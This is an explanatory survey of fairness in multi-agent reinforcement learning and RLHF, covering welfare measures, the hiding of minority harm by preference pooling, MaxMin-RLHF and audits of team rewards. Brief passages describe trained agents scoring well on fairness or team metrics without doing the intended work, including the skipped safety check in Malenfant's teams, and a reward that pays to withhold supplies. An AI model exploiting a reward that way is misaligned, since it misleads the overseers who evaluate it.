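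Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MARL*, combined three terms in a shared reward for six disaster-relief centres. Each centre decides every day how much of its supplies to hand out, store or send elsewhere. If a centre's service is the share of local demand that it meets, the daily reward is

2 × (worst centre's service) − 3 × (service gap) − 4 × (shortfall of total service below 0.6)

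The service gap is the average distance between each centre's service and the mean across centres. The last term is a floor on service, meant to prevent the centres from becoming equal by all serving people badly.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained the centres on invented disasters and tested them on a simulation of Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in 2022. They compared the trained centres with two simple rules. Under the first, centres kept all their supplies. Under the second, they served local people first and split any surplus equally among the other centres.

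| Policy | Total service | Worst centre's service, daily average | Service gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.726 | 0.276 | 0.245 |
| Share surplus equally | 0.749 | 0.419 | 0.177 |
| Trained on the shared reward | 0.686 | 0.454 | 0.126 |

Training produced the largest improvement in service at the worst-served centre, but the simple sharing rule achieved about four-fifths of that improvement and also raised total service. In the invented disasters, service at the worst-served centre did not differ by a statistically significant amount between training and the sharing rule.

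The trained policy raised service in Charlotte, the hardest-hit county, from 0.348 to 0.551. Service in Lee County, which had a surplus, fell from 0.918 to 0.766. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend an explicit limit on how far a donor's service may fall, which none of the three terms provides.

### Does the same member always lose?

Maximin, Nash welfare, the generalised Gini function and the alpha-fair score are all symmetric, so they give the rewards (1, 9) and (9, 1) the same score. A designer who scores each episode separately and then averages the scores therefore can't tell from the average whether the same agent always loses or the agents take turns losing, as the Clean Up table shows.

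Scoring agents' average returns solves part of the problem, because an agent that always does badly then lowers the score. But the score still does not depend on which agent that is. Suppose a company trains a team of robots in each of ten cities, and in every city the robot serving the hilliest district gets the lowest average return. None of the ten scores would change if the robot with the lowest return in each city were random instead.

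Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, argue that fairness measures should keep track of identities. Their standard requires every agent's outcome to lie within a tolerance band around the mean. They record how far each agent falls outside the band, ei, and then calculate

H = ½ × (|e1 − ē| + ... + |eN − ē|)

where ē is the average of those distances. During training, a penalty on H grows while its average exceeds a set budget and shrinks when it is below the budget.

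The list of distances identifies who is outside the band, but H is as symmetric as the scores it is meant to improve on. H can also be zero when returns are severely unequal. If four agents have returns of (0, 0, 10, 10) and the band has no width, each is 5 away from the mean, so H is zero. Moving 2 points from a rich agent to a poor one gives (2, 0, 8, 10) and raises H to 2, wrongly indicating that the division has become less fair. With two agents, H is always zero because both are equally far from their mean. Another passage in the paper counts only amounts above the mean, which would avoid these results.

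Fair-PPO's penalty can depend on who loses, because the designer names the groups in advance. If a patient with impaired mobility and one without it swapped outcomes, the penalty would usually change. But it covers only the groups the designer thought to compare.

### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of total reward that a team gives up for a fairer outcome:

price = (total without the fairness objective − total with it) / total without it

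For the two delivery robots, the loss in total deliveries is 33 percent at α = 1 and 50 percent under maximin. All of this loss comes from giving charges to the robot that makes fewer deliveries per charge.

Fairness can also lower the total return when agents coordinate poorly. Suppose the two agents in the small Clean Up choose their jobs independently, and training maximises the sum of the logarithms of their expected returns. Their best option is for each to clean half the time. In half of all episodes they both pick the same job and get nothing, so each averages 2.5 apples and the total is 5 instead of 10. If they swapped jobs on a schedule, each would average 5 and none of the total would be lost. The schedule already scores highest under this objective, but to follow it the agents need some signal of whose turn it is.

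In practice, researchers calculate the price of fairness against whatever the comparison team learned to do, so it can be negative. It was about −200 percent in Xu and colleagues' seven-agent game, where the total tripled under the fairness objective. No fairness objective can beat the best possible total, so training on the sum must have fallen far short of it. In the hurricane simulation, the trained policy delivered 5 percent less total service than keeping everything and 8 percent less than sharing surplus equally.

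A replication by Adema and colleagues shows that an agent can score well on fairness for reasons other than its fairness objective. They tested FairDICE, a method that trains one agent from recorded behaviour and uses an α-fair score to balance the agent's several goals. In the continuous-control experiments, a coding error had given every recorded action the same weight, so the agents only imitated the recordings, yet they still scored well on Nash welfare. With the error corrected, most settings of the method's main parameter did worse than plain imitation, although α had the expected effect in simpler tasks.

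### Levelling down

Critics of equality object that it can be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call levelling down. Levelling down lowers alpha-fair scores and the generalised Gini function, because both give every member's return a positive weight. It doesn't lower the maximin score if the lowest return stays the same, as when returns of (1, 9) are cut to (1, 1).

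Penalties on gaps can reward levelling down, even with a floor. Suppose all six relief centres face the same demand and each meets 60 percent of it. The daily reward is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If one centre finds extra supplies and meets 90 percent, nobody loses, but the service gap rises to 0.083 and the reward falls to 0.95. The reward would be higher if the centre left the extra supplies in storage. The floor doesn't prevent this, because total service never falls below 0.6. A score that always increases when someone gains would avoid the problem.

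Low output does not always mean levelling down, though. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten training methods and a random policy in a task where four agents share one server. One method, WQMIX, kept the server busy only 35 percent of the time, and the researchers treat its low inequality as a trivial result of low output. But its least-served agent used the server 6 percent of the time, more than the least-served agent did under any other method. SOTO kept the server busy 99 percent of the time, but its least-served agent got essentially nothing. WQMIX therefore ranks first under maximin of everything compared, even though it left the server mostly idle. An equal division of a fully used server would give each agent 25 percent, and none of the methods came close to that.

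### When some members contribute more

An equal outcome can be unfair to a member who did more of the work. Under maximin, the fast robot gets a quarter of the charges and delivers as many parcels as the slow one. If each robot's owner earns money per parcel, the owner who paid for a better machine earns no more than the other owner.

One reply is that a score can favour the worse-off without requiring equal outcomes. At α = 1 the robots receive equal charges, but the fast one still benefits from its speed, delivering 15 parcels while the other delivers 5. A designer who thinks the robots have equal claims to electricity, but not to income, may find that division fair.

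Another approach is to require equality only among members with the same claim. Nguyen and colleagues limit their standard to agents with "equal entitlement", and Zimmer and colleagues assume that all users are identical. La Malfa and colleagues test one version of their penalty that compares impaired and unimpaired patients only within the same priority level, so treating urgent cases faster doesn't count as an inequality. The results were mixed. With one setting, the gap between impaired and unimpaired patients fell from 8.10 to 7.44 at low priority and from 5.32 to 5.19 at high priority, but rose from 5.30 to 5.39 at the level in between.

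Such a comparison is only as fair as the factor it controls for. If the hospital's priority levels already underrate impaired patients, comparing patients within each level will hide that bias.

Contribution is also hard to separate from luck. In the resource chase, the agents start at different sizes and every catch makes the next one easier, so a large total may reflect a head start more than effort. In Clean Up, the agent that collects no apples may be the one whose cleaning made them grow. Equalising returns there brings the cleaner's return closer to its contribution.

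## When does an average over people hide harm to a minority?

The average across a model's users can rise while a minority gets worse answers, just as a team's total can rise while one agent earns nothing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) allows this because it merges many people's choices into one reward. Merging also loses information about how strongly people feel, so optimizing the reward can leave a minority worse off than optimizing a true average of welfare would.

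### How RLHF pools people's choices

The reward model in RLHF gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to predict which of two answers a person will pick. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer scores d points more than the other, the probability that a person picks it is

σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

A score difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. The language model then trains on these scores, with a limit on how far it can move from its starting point.

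This formula suits a single person whose choices are slightly noisy, but RLHF applies it to everyone's choices together. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the result is an average. The fitted model predicts each group's probability of picking an answer, weighted by that group's share of the comparisons:

P(A over B) = share of group 1 × P1(A over B) + share of group 2 × P2(A over B) + ...

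A group's weight in the average depends on how many of the comparisons its members labelled. A group that makes up 20 percent of users but supplies 5 percent of the comparisons has a weight of 5 percent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the resulting reward as that of a "mythical user", whose tastes may match nobody's.

### When the average and the choices disagree

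Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 point for the majority and worse by 3 points for a minority. If the minority's share of the population is p, switching everyone from B to A changes mean welfare by

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

The mean therefore favours A until the minority reaches 25 percent.

RLHF trains only on people's choices. Each member of the majority picks A with probability 0.73 and each member of the minority with probability 0.05. If the minority is a fraction p of the population, A is picked in a fraction 0.73(1 − p) + 0.05p of comparisons, which stays above half until the minority reaches about 34 percent of the population.

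| Minority share | Change in mean welfare with A | Choices for A | Better on average | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6 | 66% | A | A |
| 20% | +0.2 | 59% | A | A |
| 30% | −0.2 | 53% | B | A |
| 40% | −0.6 | 46% | B | B |

When the minority makes up between 25 and 34 percent of people, the training signal is worse for them than a true average would be, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. A 1-point preference raises a person's chance of choosing the preferred option from 50 percent by 23 percentage points, and a 3-point preference raises it by 45. Members of the minority therefore have only about twice as much influence each, although they care three times as much.

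Nobody's influence can exceed 50 percentage points. If each member of the minority were 1,000 points worse off under A, A would lose on the mean once the minority reached 0.1 percent of people, but it would still win on pooled choices up to a minority share of about 32 percent.

Better measurement doesn't help below 25 percent, because the mean itself favours A. The objection in that case is Rawls's, that the gains and losses fall on different people.

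How often the minority gets A depends on how hard training pursues the reward. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a model fitted to pooled choices has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a labeller at random for each question and following that person's choice. The proof assumes that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and that labellers see the same mix of questions as users. With a minority of 30 percent, a model fitted this way gives A 53 percent of the time. Training that maximises the reward without limit would give A every time, because A's score is slightly higher.

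### The conditions for hidden harm

The harm in this example requires a small group with opposed preferences and large losses, and a model that can't tell its members from other users. Changing any of these shrinks or removes the problem. If the minority were 40 percent of users, pooled choices would favour B. If the minority also liked A, even slightly, nobody would lose. If the stakes were a tenth as large, with a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.3, the curve would be nearly straight and pooled choices would switch to B at 25.1 percent, almost exactly where the mean does. A model that recognised the minority could give its members B.

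With a minority of 10 percent, A wins 66 percent of comparisons. A population in which everyone preferred A by about 0.68 points would produce the same 66 percent, and nobody in it would be worse off. The pooled figure alone can't distinguish the two populations.

### Preferences that leave no trace in the data

Gölz and colleagues measure how much welfare a trained policy can lose with a ratio called distortion. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means people could have been twice as well off on average in that case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how reliably people pick the answer they prefer.

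In the paper's central example, comparisons hide a minority's strong preference. Suppose β = 5 and about one person in five values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. In comparisons with A, the few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones, so choices split evenly. Choices between any two other answers also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data will reveal which answer is A.

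For this reason, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves that limit. It fits no reward and instead looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in pairwise choices. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when the model has to stay close to its starting point. But NLHF would not fix the two-answer example, because with only two answers it also follows whichever one wins more than half the choices.

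Pooling can also favour a minority at everyone else's expense. Suppose 97 percent of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3 percent value B at 1 and the others at 0. With β = 5, B wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons with C, and A wins 3.2 percent. If labellers almost always compare A and B with C rather than with each other, B gets the higher reward. RLHF then pushes a model that can rarely produce C towards B, although A's average utility is more than six times as high.

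Distortion depends only on the average, so a policy with low distortion can still harm a minority. In the first example, when the minority is 20 percent, always giving A has the lowest possible distortion.

### What happened in experiments

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pooling preferences, using 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. A third of the raters preferred short answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicted 46.9 percent of choices correctly, worse than guessing. Its accuracy was 56.2 percent for the best-served group and 40.3 percent for the worst. Sorting the raters into three clusters and training a reward model for each raised overall accuracy to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between groups from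 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The paper calls the best-served group the majority and the other two minorities, but each group had 20 raters. The experiment shows that merging conflicting tastes produces poor predictions, but it can't show that larger groups dominate smaller ones. The best-served group may have done better because its taste was a compromise. For instance, technical answers fell between the short and detailed ones in length. The researchers also did not train a language model with the reward models.

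Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with different preferences, varied the sizes of the groups, and trained one reward model on each mixture. The last column below averages the model's accuracy on the two groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
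| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. The weighted average accuracy was still slightly higher than with equal groups, so a developer who tracked only that average would have seen no decline.

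Both experiments used simulated people. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas and answers from language models. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how that person would fare under different rules, compared with a random choice between the options. Among 2,387 people who compared language-model answers, pooled RLHF left some worse off than random choice. A policy that maximised average welfare did too, so pooling was not the only cause.

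They also prove that the random-labeller lottery can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group strongly opposes something the majority only mildly wants. Their four datasets did not generally contain that pattern. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how much they cared. These data suggest that the extreme cases in the theory, though possible, may be uncommon.

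### When the model can tell people apart

Giving different people different answers can remove the conflict. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, start with two equally common types of user and two answers, each worth 1 to one type and 0 to the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy given each user's type can achieve 1. But if the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, personalising gains nothing, and the distortion limit for a single policy still applies.

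A model usually has only partial information about which users are in the minority. Suppose the minority in the A-and-B example is 10 percent of users, and the model sees a cue, such as a saved instruction, that 60 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority have. Among users with the cue, 40 percent belong to the minority. That is above the 25 percent threshold, so giving all of them B raises the mean. Everyone else gets A. If everyone got A, mean welfare would be 0.60 points higher than if everyone got B. Using the cue increases that gain to 0.69 points. But the 40 percent of the minority without the cue still lose 3 points each, and they are now a smaller share of the users who get A.

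People also belong to several groups at once. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 combinations, and a separate model for each would have little data. Brodkey and colleagues propose keeping one mix of answers per group and giving each person a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. Each comparison updates the mixes for all of that person's groups.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. The groups were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, plus one group containing everyone. Methods that served everyone the same mix raised average welfare above that of a randomly chosen coffee, but left several groups worse off than the random choice did. The researchers also measured distortion, which compares each group's welfare with what its own best fixed mix would have given it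 (higher is worse). For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.28 under NLHF, which learns from pooled choices, compared with 1.12 for random coffee and 1.08 for the group-based method.

In a second test, a language model played 16 kinds of reader and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Random selection did worst, with a worst-group distortion of 1.74, against 1.36 for NLHF and 1.07 for the group-based method. Pooling preferences does less harm where people agree, and here two of the six answers were false and rarely any reader's favourite, so learning to avoid them helped readers generally.

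Personalisation can't help when people have to share one outcome. A kidney goes to one patient, whatever each observer would prefer. An answer can also affect people outside the conversation, and adapting it to the user doesn't help them.

### One statement for a whole group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) studied this case in an early language-model experiment, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of people in Britain to write opinions on political questions, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model to draft a statement that everyone in a group could accept. The model wrote 16 drafts. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, based on that member's written opinion, and a welfare function combined the predictions to pick one.

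This method kept the individual predictions separate until the last step, unlike ordinary RLHF. In about 41 percent of the rounds where members disagreed at the start, everyone agreed at least somewhat with a statement.

To find out whether individual opinions mattered, the researchers sometimes left one or two of a group's five opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. The omitted members agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. They rated the quality of the writing about the same as the others did, so the effect of the omission was visible only in the agreement ratings.

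Participants whose views were included did not always get their way either. In one group of three, a participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths, while the other two broadly supported the existing limits. The model's statement used some of the dissenter's reasons but endorsed the current limits, with stricter enforcement and more education about fuel and pollution.

Bakker and colleagues also compared picking drafts by the mean, by Nash welfare and by the least satisfied member, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. Drafts chosen by the mean already raised the lowest agreement in the group, which may have left little room for the other rules to do better. The researchers had also removed questions likely to attract extremist views, and about half the rounds had no initial disagreement, so sharp conflicts were probably rarer than in public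 debate.

### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF applies the maximin rule to RLHF. It assigns each labeller to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

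In a small test with GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

A larger test covered three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 using each group's preferences to compare the trained models with the original. After ordinary RLHF on a 10:1 mixture, GPT-4 favored the new model for the minority only 45 to 46 percent of the time, so training had made the answers slightly worse for that group. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figure was 56 to 60 percent. But MaxMin-RLHF learned from equal numbers of people in each group, so the closest comparison is ordinary RLHF on equal groups, where the figure was 52 to 54 percent.

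MaxMin-RLHF is much less effective when the minority is rare in the training data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that the method needed a minority share of roughly 20 percent to bring the minority near parity. Each group has a separate reward model that learns only from that group's comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons in total, a minority of 1 percent supplies ten, so the method may optimize heavily for a reward that poorly reflects the minority's preferences.

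SharedRep-RLHF tries to fix this by learning common traits from everyone's data. One layer of the reward model represents traits such as brevity or correctness, and each group has its own weights on them. A small group then needs only enough data to estimate its weights. The table shows how well the trained models satisfied the minority in two tasks. With the minority's true reward, MaxMin training scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

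| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF for minorities of 15 and 20 percent, possibly because those groups had enough data to learn from separately. The researchers also gave both groups a common preference in each task, for brevity in the reviews and for correct answers in mathematics. A minority that had nothing in common with the majority would gain less.

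A designer can also set a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen level, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In the A-and-B example with a minority of 10 percent, always giving A leaves each majority member 0.5 points better off than a random choice would and each minority member 1.5 points worse off, for a mean gain of 0.3. If nobody may do worse than random, the model has to give each answer half the time, and there is no gain. If minority members may lose up to 0.5 points each, the model can give A two-thirds of the time, for a mean gain of 0.1.

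When there are many questions, a floor may reduce average welfare less, because a group can lose on one question and win on another. In the language-model data, tighter floors still lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to meet.

### The case against always protecting the worst-off group

A designer first has to know which group is worst off, and may not be able to tell from the data. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the number of comparisons needed to identify it can grow with the fourth power of 1/gap, where the gap measures how clearly that group differs from the others. At that rate, a gap half as large requires sixteen times as many comparisons.

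A second problem, which more data won't solve, is that choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model therefore changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group appears to have the lowest reward. Someone has to set a common zero point, such as the random choice that Wojtowicz and colleagues use as a baseline.

People may also exaggerate. If the group with the lowest reported welfare gets all the weight, its members gain by reporting extreme dissatisfaction. Simple votes avoid this problem because they count only which answer each person prefers. But they ignore strength of feeling, which would have protected the minority between 25 and 34 percent. A designer who wants to use strength of feeling has to trust people's reports of it or find a way to check them.

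Group boundaries are also open to dispute. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn against treating Malaysian users as people with one shared preference. They cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that split 49 to 48 percent over keeping special privileges for the Bumiputera, a category covering Malays and indigenous peoples. Among Malay respondents, 73 percent favoured keeping them, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. A model that protected Malaysians as a single group would hide this division, and one that protected Malays as a single group would still misjudge more than a quarter of them. Smaller groups represent their members better but supply less data, and at the extreme the worst-off group is a single unusual labeller.

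Sometimes no group needs special protection because several answers are acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79 percent of prompts, a majority accepted each of at least two answers, so choosing a single winner discarded an answer with majority support. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and independent random judgments at that rate would produce a figure of about 80 percent, so the result is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it looks. Still, an answer that nearly everyone accepts may be a better choice than one that most people love and a few can't tolerate.

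Some preferences should not determine what a model does. Suppose a small group wants answers that demean another group. Each refusal lowers the small group's reward, so it may count as the worst-off group under maximin, and the model would then be trained to satisfy it. A group that wants a false answer raises a similar problem, and Chua and colleagues point out that an unpopular answer isn't necessarily a valid one. Bakker and colleagues dealt with this by removing questions before collecting any opinions. A welfare function can't determine which preferences to exclude, because its only input is how satisfied each group is. Someone has to exclude them beforehand, and could also exclude a minority whose views are merely unpopular.

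## How can an evaluator see who loses behind a rising team score?

An evaluator has to record each member's rewards and actions, and follow the same members over many episodes, to find a loss behind a rising team score. No single measure is enough, because the total, the worst-off member's return, Nash welfare and the Gini index can each make a bad outcome look acceptable. A badly chosen averaging period can do the same.

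### An audit of four robots

Suppose four warehouse robots, A to D, each earn a point for every parcel they deliver. Fallen boxes sometimes block the aisles, and clearing them earns nothing. After further training on the team total, the robots deliver 48 parcels a day instead of 40. An evaluator can check who lost out in six steps:

1. Keep the reward vector for every day, not just its sum.
2. Give each robot a permanent label. Sorting each day's returns from highest to lowest would erase who came last.
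3. Choose the averaging window before looking at the results. Here it is 30 days.
4. Report the total, the worst-off return, Nash welfare and each robot's share of the work.
5. Train a matched team on individual reward, with the same robots, tasks and amount of training.
6. Repeat the test with fresh random seeds, which determine such things as where the boxes fall.

| 30-day averages | Before | After |
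|---|---|---|
| Returns of A, B, C and D | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (16, 16, 15, 1) |
| Total | 40 | 48 |
| Worst-off return | 10 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 10 | 7.9 |
| D's share of the clearing | 25% | 85% |

Robot D now does most of the clearing, which lets the others deliver more. If D had cleared nothing, the evaluator would look instead for a broken wheel or a lazy agent. The evaluator needs to record work separately from the score, because a team can score well without anyone doing the work, as when Malenfant's teams succeeded without doing the safety check.

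The matched team helps identify the cause. If its returns are (9, 9, 9, 9), the shared reward probably explains D's loss. If they are (13, 12, 12, 1), D does badly under either reward, perhaps because its charger is far from the shelves. Grupen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their pursuers.

Fresh seeds are necessary because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to fall below the true value. If all four robots truly average 10 parcels and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the lowest estimate will be about 9 on average. The evaluator should use one set of days to identify the worst-performing robot and a separate set to measure its performance.

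An evaluator can retrain the team from scratch to test whether the unequal roles arose by chance. A different robot may end up clearing the aisles in each run, so the evaluator should find the lowest individual return in each trained team before averaging across teams. The pursuers' fairness score also had to be calculated separately for each team.

Pooling different models can also hide what each one does. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game's logic unchanged but changed how often the models cooperated. A model's highest and lowest cooperation rates differed by an average of 25 percentage points, but the highest and lowest pooled rates differed by only 15, because some models became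 more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

### How long should the averaging window be?

Results measured over a long period can hide a shorter stretch in which someone does badly. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends each country 10,000 doses a month. The other sends country A 20,000 a month for two months, then does the same for country B. Each country gets 40,000 doses under either plan. But after two months of the second plan, B has received none, and people there may fall ill while they wait.

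An evaluator who checks over too short a period can miss turn-taking. Alamdari and colleagues also imagine giving three children 24 doughnuts, one at a time. If the children take strict turns, their totals match only after every third doughnut, so a check after each one would find inequality two-thirds of the time. An evaluator could instead check at regular intervals or after certain events, such as every million doses delivered. The right interval depends on how long a person can go without a share before being harmed.

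*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a compromise that gives older allocations less weight. This may help a planner decide whom to serve next, but it is a poor record of past harm. Suppose each month's doses count half as much as the next month's. At the end of the plan that serves A first, A's score is 7,500 and B's is 30,000, so B appears well ahead even though B had to wait.

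An evaluator can also measure over a long window and record how long each member waits between successes. Agents A and B each win four times whether the order of wins is AAAABBBB or ABABABAB, but B waits four rounds for its first win in the first order and only one round in the second.

The Honey-Jar Game shows how much a total can leave out. Agents repeatedly compete for one prize, worth 100 points to an agent that reaches it alone. If several arrive together, each gets a small share, but if all do, nobody gets anything. The best plan is to take turns. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) measured fairness as the average return divided by the highest. Trained teams of three or more scored above 0.92 out of 1 on this measure, yet they took turns less well than agents that moved at random.

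A companion paper, *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), reports turn-taking scores for teams of three, on a scale where perfect rotation scores 1. Trained agents scored 0.134 and random agents 0.359. The trained agents used a deliberately simple learning method, so a better method might score higher. A low score doesn't prove that any agent was shut out, because the score also falls when agents collide, which can hurt all of them equally. Waiting times and win counts for each agent are easier to interpret.

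### How each measure can mislead

The team fairness score from the pursuit study, I(R;Z), can look good even when the whole team does badly. Grupen and colleagues found that pursuers scripted to run straight at the evader were poor at catching a faster one, yet scored almost the same as the equivariant team. An evaluator therefore needs to read the score together with the capture rate.

Some fairness ratios leave out agents that receive nothing. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe one that divides the lowest positive return by the highest. It gives returns of (50, 50, 0) a perfect score of 1 because it ignores the agent with zero.

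In a symmetric two-player game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the Gini index mostly measures how much one player exploited the other. Both players face the same payoffs, so their scores for a round differ only when one defects and the other cooperates. The table uses the payoffs from Han and colleagues, rescaled so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0.

| Ten rounds of play | Returns | Total | Gini index |
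|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | (8, 8) | 16 | 0 |
| Both always defect | (4, 4) | 8 | 0 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | (5, 5) | 10 | 0 |
| One always exploits the other | (10, 0) | 10 | 0.5 |

The gap in returns between two players is the number of rounds in which one exploited the other, minus the number in which the reverse happened. The Gini index divides that gap by twice their total return. Of the 12,000 pairs in the full data, which include a sixth model, 31.9 percent had no gap. A low Gini index in these games doesn't show that the models aim for equality, since two players who always defect also get equal returns.

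The Gini index also becomes unreliable when returns can be negative. For example, returns of 3 and −2 give an index of 2.5, although its normal maximum is 1.

Nash welfare depends on where zero is, so adding a constant to every return, as researchers often do, can change which policy scores higher. If the evaluator adds 5 to each warehouse robot's return, Nash welfare rises from 15.0 before the extra training to 15.2 after it. The new policy now looks better, although D has still lost nine of its ten parcels.

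The worst-off robot's return is 1 in both (16, 16, 15, 1) and (45, 1, 1, 1), even though the second leaves three robots with almost nothing instead of one. For a small team, the evaluator can show this difference by publishing the whole reward vector.

### People in two disadvantaged groups

An evaluator needs group averages to assess a large population, but these can hide how badly people who belong to two disadvantaged groups fare. Suppose a delivery service has 100 customers with impaired mobility and 100 rural customers, and ten people are in both groups. Those ten get one parcel each a month, while the other 90 in each group get 11 each. Both groups average 10 parcels per person. If all other customers also average 10, neither group appears to be at a disadvantage.

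Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* that d ways of grouping people produce 2^d combined groups, so ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024. To avoid checking each combined group separately, their method uses one algorithm to search for the group whose reward falls furthest below a required minimum and another to adjust the policy to raise that group's reward.

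The basic formula adds up the reward that reaches a group, so a small group can score low even if each member is well served. The method allows a different minimum for each group, which can correct this. Noise is also a bigger problem with 1,024 groups. Even if all of them were equally well off, chance alone would typically make the lowest estimate more than three standard errors too low, so the evaluator would again need fresh data to confirm a loss.

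The method produces a mixture of policies, and averaging over them can also hide harm. Suppose the minimum is 10, and a group gets 0 under one policy and 20 under another. Using each policy half the time meets the minimum on average, but the group gets nothing in half the episodes. Eaton and colleagues address this by counting only shortfalls, so a surplus under one policy can't cancel a shortfall under another.

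### How often does the choice of measure matter?

The measures often agree in simple games. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared total payoff, the worst-off player's payoff and Nash welfare across 1,535 scenarios, each based on one of six two-player games. The scenarios describe choices such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same outcomes were best by all three measures in 90 percent of scenarios, and every disagreement was in a scenario based on Chicken.

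In Chicken, each player either gives way or presses on, and both do worst if neither gives way. The table shows one possible set of payoffs. Because payoffs can be negative, the benchmark calculates Nash welfare by multiplying the players' gains over their lowest possible payoff, here −10.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Worst-off payoff | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 169 |
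| Only one gives way | (5, 1) | 6 | 1 | 165 |
| Neither gives way | (−10, −10) | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The total is the same for the first two outcomes, while by the other measures it is better for both players to give way. Such ties occurred in 33 percent of the 379 Chicken scenarios. In another 6.1 percent, or about 23 scenarios, the total was higher when only one player gave way. For example, if the player that presses on got 6 instead of 5, the total would be 7, compared with 6 when both give way. The Nash product would also be higher, at 176 compared with 169, because measuring gains from the low starting point of −10 makes the difference between 3 and 1 proportionally small.

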